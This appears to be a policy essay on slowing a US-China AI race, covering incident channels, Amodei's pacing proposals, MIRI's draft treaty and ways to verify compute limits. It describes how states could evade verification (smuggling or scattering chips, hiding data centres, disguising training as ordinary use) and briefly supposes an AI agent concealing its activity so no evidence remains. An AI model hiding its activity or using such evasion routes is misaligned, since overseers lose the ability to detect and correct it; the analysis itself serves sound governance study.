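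The Incidents at Sea Agreement went further than a hotline by setting rules for how crews behaved. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and they had to signal what they were about to do. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. By American naval accounts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 in the early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s and other causes may have contributed, but the agreement survived when relations later worsened. It could not prevent deliberate collisions, and in 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that Moscow claimed.

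The United States and China have held maritime safety talks since 1998, though China suspended them for a time after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022. Officials met most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries also discussed crisis communications in Washington earlier that month. But they have not finished the memorandum on preventing crises that China announced in September, partly because American officials disagree about it.

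The nuclear accident convention is closest to what an AI channel would need, because it requires a government to report its own failures. The Soviet Union did not tell other countries about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September, and the United States and China later joined. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary under the convention, and governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

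The convention's record since then is mixed. Japan began reporting to the IAEA within hours of the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it could hardly have hidden a disaster shown on television worldwide. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to a Russian nuclear site, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia may not have broken the convention, but the case shows that a government may stay silent when it thinks it can. Radiation at least gave other countries independent evidence, whereas an AI agent that conceals its activity might leave none, and the victim might not know which country the agent came from.

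### What a channel leaves unchanged

Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. The quoted phrase also fairly describes an incident channel, which can keep an accident from turning into a war but does not change what a state gains by deploying first.

In the two-state example from the start, if each state would lose 60 in a disaster, both deploy and each expects −12.4. Suppose a channel makes an accident less likely to lead to war and so cuts that loss to 45. Both states still deploy, so the channel has not slowed the race, but it has made the race less harmful, since each state now expects about −9.6.

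A channel could also do harm where fear of escalation was holding the states back. If each would lose 110, waiting is an equilibrium in which each gets 0. If a channel cut the loss to 90, a state that deployed alone would expect to gain 1, so waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. Both would deploy and expect about −18. This effect, called risk compensation, is a weak objection to the present channel. Neither country seems to be holding back its AI for fear that an accident might start a war, and a channel helps states that would deploy anyway.

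The dialogue might affect the race more than the channel does. In the models of pacing, the less worried government decides whether both can hold back, and Washington and Beijing have little shared evidence about the danger. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the talks could help each side understand the risks, although he suspects the September summit already achieved about as much as the relationship allows. The two governments would have to describe near misses as well as emergencies to bring their estimates of the danger closer together. So far they have promised to exchange only views, testing methods and warnings of serious incidents.

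## Agreed limits and how they could be checked

A binding limit would go further than the warnings and principles that the United States and China have agreed on. How much it slowed a race would depend on what it restricted and whether each side could tell that the other was complying.

### What a limit could restrict

A cap on training limits how much computation developers can use to train a model. While the cap holds, no state can gain an advantage by being the first to deploy a model above it, because no such model exists. States would still hurry to use the models below the cap. If they expected the cap to rise on a known date, they would also prepare to start training larger models that day.

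A waiting period between finishing an AI model and using it doesn't reduce the reward for winning the race, but if all developers wait equally long, none falls behind and they can spend the time on testing. If "use" means only public release, a developer can still use the new model to help build its successor during the wait, which may be the model's most valuable use.

A limit on particular uses, such as letting AI choose military targets, reduces what a state can win by deploying first. In the two-state example from the start, when each state would lose 60 in a disaster, deploying was better whatever the rival did. Suppose an agreement on uses halves the stakes, so that the winner gains 5 instead of 10 and the loser loses 6 instead of 12. A state that deploys alone now gains 5 but has an expected disaster loss of 6, so it ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 from waiting. A state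 that expects its rival to deploy would still do the same, but only by a small margin, since deploying yields −11.9 and waiting yields −12. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each state prefers to wait if it expects the other to wait, so a promise to wait could hold. However, the system would still exist, and an army could switch it to a forbidden use in minutes.

Checkpoints are another option. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system in which developers could not take a model past a certain level of capability until they had shown that it had specific safety properties. This would give them a reason to speed up their safety research.

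### Four proposals

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. The statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is not binding.

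In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) says he wants a law that would bind companies, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule that keeps capability from advancing faster than safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the speed limit would apply for 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a much more capable model. During that time, the company could use the model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed a capability threshold without matching progress on safety, though Amodei proposes no specific thresholds.

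The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full two or three months, a seven-month lead over China would cover two or three waits. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

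Bills before Congress would also bind only companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. None of these rules would make a Chinese company wait. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei would restrain China by tightening controls on chips and on remote access to data centres. He also wants the two governments to coordinate on safety, but the legal limits he proposes don't depend on it.

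A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, would bind states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have each government promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The halt could last decades. Its main rules on training are:

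- **Above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations:** no training, apart from approved exceptions. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve each training run.
- **Existing models:** people can keep using them, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The draft would also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), likewise called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

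MIRI's draft treaty may already be out of date. It aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that once such systems exist, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors had become the main reason for faster progress. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls on running models too.

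Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is the least defined of the four. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on it at a summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's aims as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The compact would commit governments, but G20 declarations are not legally binding, and none of these aims caps training or sets a speed for development.

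Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, retelling a Politico report, adds that the compact will need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it will take. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact's most useful product may be the technical standards that Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish for discussion, since governments would need a common way to test models before they could enforce any limit based on capability.

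| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Nothing yet; it asks for tools |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier companies under American law | Using new models to build their successors; capability that outruns safety |
| MIRI's draft treaty | States, which must then control their companies | Training, research and unmonitored chips |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, politically but not legally | No fixed limit so far |

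### One treaty without inspectors and one with them

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within two years of signing the treaty, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that hid weapons work behind medical research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

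After the Sverdlovsk release of 1979, Washington accused Moscow of breaking the treaty but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years. The lack of inspections also helped false beliefs survive on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had thought the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

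Inspectors might not have caught everything, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. The United States kept its promise without any verification, but it had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military need for them when it had nuclear ones. An unchecked limit can therefore hold for a state that doesn't much want the weapon. In another example of the transparency-security trade-off, the US government rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence and commercial secrets.

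The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspectors. The two superpowers exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, checked them in person and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. They continued short-notice inspections until 2001, as scheduled. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s. They accused Russia publicly in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

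The timing suggests that the inspections helped, though relations had also worsened by then, and inspectors at old missile bases might have missed a new missile at a test range. Their task was also easier than checking AI would be. The treaty banned every missile of that type, so finding one proved a violation. Most uses of chips would remain legal under an AI agreement, so inspectors could not prove a violation just by finding a data centre full of them.

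### How quickly cheating must come to light

A limit can hold without an outside enforcer if the gain from cheating before the rival responds is smaller than the loss from the race that follows. The Soviet biological weapons programme did not meet this condition, because it stayed mostly hidden for years and did not lead the United States to restart its own programme.

Suppose that secret AI work gives a state a benefit of 2 units a month, and that a renewed race would leave it 15 units worse off than if both sides had kept the limit. The total gain reaches 15 units after seven and a half months, so the limit holds if the rival can discover the cheating and respond before then. But the monthly gain might grow as each model helps to build the next. The right-hand column assumes that it grows by 20% each month.

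| Months until the rival responds | Total gain at a steady 2 a month | Total gain if it grows by 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 12 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 18 | 41.6 |
| 12 | 24 | 79.2 |

If the gains from cheating grow over time, the deadline for a response falls to about five months. Cutting the response time from nine months to three would turn a net gain from cheating of 26.6 into a net loss of 7.7. Increasing the loss from a race helps much less. If that loss doubled from 15 to 30, the deadline would move only from 5 to 7.6 months. A government that thought racing was fairly safe and put its loss at 5 would cheat unless it expected a response within a little over two months.

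These deadlines include the time the rival needs to act. If the rival needs two months to confirm a breach and restart its own programme, it has to detect the cheating within three months. MIRI's draft would have countries update their lists of chips every 90 days, which could use up all of that time.

Inspectors also can't guarantee that they will find a secret project by a certain date. If their chance of finding it is the same each month and the rival responds immediately, that chance must be at least 28%, which means finding the project after at most 3.6 months on average. The average must be shorter than five months because a state that hides its cheating for unusually long gains so much.

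### Counting chips and watching data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few factories can make them. MIRI's draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. (The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies sets its limit nearly 50 times higher.) Countries would list each cluster's chips and location, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

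Comparing these lists with factory output and sales records could reveal missing chips. A state could evade the count by smuggling chips, understating its factories' output, or scattering chips among sites too small to declare. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new chips would not be enough, because the danger comes from all unmonitored chips, including those already sold.

Inspectors have long kept accounts of nuclear material, but no comparable international register of AI chips exists. Software can estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip responds to distant servers, though the owner may be able to switch the software off. A complete register would show each country's total computing power and probably the location of some military sites.

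Satellites can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger showed. This is the most mature method and reveals little that isn't already visible from above. A state could try to avoid detection by using smaller sites, building underground or hiding its computers inside factories that already use a lot of electricity.

But finding a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. A government could declare every chip it owned and still break MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ operations. At their theoretical top speed, chips equal to Horinger's could perform that many in about three and a half hours.

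### Confirming what a computation was for

Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. The developer could keep a log and save copies of the model during training, so that inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts and compare the results. If 2% of the parts are false, repeating 100 of them gives an 87% chance of catching at least one. This method checks only what the developer has logged, so it can't find work on hidden computers. Inspectors could also measure the traffic between chips, because chips usually exchange much more data when training a model than when running one. But a developer might disguise training as ordinary use, and some newer training methods already consist largely of running the model.

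Checking how chips are used is the least mature part of verification. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. These checks would also reveal the most. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. Inspectors couldn't take away storage devices, but they could still leak what they remembered.

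In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that the risk of exposing secrets puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or a verifiable mark. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The scheme could help check promises about military use, such as the one made in Shenzhen. But a state that wanted to cheat could leave off the mark, and the scheme would not limit how capable the systems became.

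### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Routine visits can confirm that declared chips are where they should be, and surprise inspections can test suspicions about undeclared sites. A host could delay the inspectors while it wiped its computers, although the chips and electricity records would be harder to hide. Inspection is well established in other fields. The IAEA, for example, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but nobody has tried inspecting AI on that scale.

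Politics can also make a strong right of inspection useless. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. In MIRI's draft, an executive council must approve such inspections. The council starts with the United States and China as members and can act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country gather its own intelligence.

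Evaluators who work inside a company can detect what counting chips would not, including whether the company is using a new model to build the next one. Amodei considers them the key to checking any promise to slow down and compares them to bank supervisors. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says OpenAI has made the same commitment. But he reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. American companies that hesitate to open up to American evaluators are unlikely to welcome Chinese ones.

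Whistleblowers and spies can reveal research that uses few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and reward those who report violations. But to hide a project, a state could rely on a small, loyal team and punish anyone who talked. Hiding one will probably become easier as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know about it. Intelligence agencies have the most experience finding secret projects, but the work is slow and patchy. A government that makes an accusation may also have to choose between exposing its source and not being believed.

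No single method has to be very good. If counting chips, watching data centres and listening to insiders could each expose a project independently, with monthly chances of 10%, 10% and 12%, the combined monthly chance would be 29%, just above the 28% required in the example. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a state that hid its chips well would probably also choose its staff carefully.

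### When software improves faster than chips can be counted

MIRI's draft relies on small clusters being slow. A group of 16 H100 chips takes about a week to perform 10²² operations, so it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could take about 12 weeks to produce a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ operations. After four years, they could do it in nine days. Single discoveries can matter even more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

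This is why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues regret the research ban but consider it unavoidable, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The research ban is also the hardest part to verify, since one person can have an idea that changes what a small cluster can do.

Amodei would set limits by capability instead of computation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a capability test may reveal the danger only once the model exists. A cap on computation can be applied before training but goes out of date. Using both seems better, with regulators lowering the cap as methods improve and testing the models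 developers build under it.

### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Under their draft agreement, members would therefore deny chips to countries that refused to join, impose sanctions on them and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. The concentration of chip-making in Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, would help. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

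Such an agreement would still have to work much better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because four countries outside that treaty now have the bomb, and Scher and colleagues regard even one superintelligence as an intolerable failure. A member could also leave openly, and inspections would then no longer help. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips makes it easier to restart quickly, and that dismantling the chips and factories might extend the time needed to a decade or more. Their proposal still lets countries keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

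Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This is a strong argument against one side stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that China joined and inspectors could check. Because the technology for such checks is missing, his claim that a pause is infeasible is easier to defend than his claim that it is undesirable.

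### Who monitors the monitors

A body that tracks every large group of chips and can question researchers would be very powerful. Under MIRI's draft, its director could immediately lower the training limits in an emergency for 30 days, or longer if the executive council approved. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission for medium-sized training runs in any member country. They might use that power to protect their countries' companies as well as to prevent danger, and a government could use the records of chips and researchers to target its critics.

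Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the system, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that succeeded in controlling superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is less persuasive to people who doubt that superintelligence is near or that anyone could control it. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards, but their council would begin with only two members.

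The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a body that works with the United Nations and has legitimacy beyond any single coalition. It also proposes a General Assembly process on how to verify limits on AI. Giving more countries a say would make it harder for the United States and China to misuse the system. But it could also slow every decision, including whether to inspect, and a delay of a few months might be enough for a country to gain from cheating.
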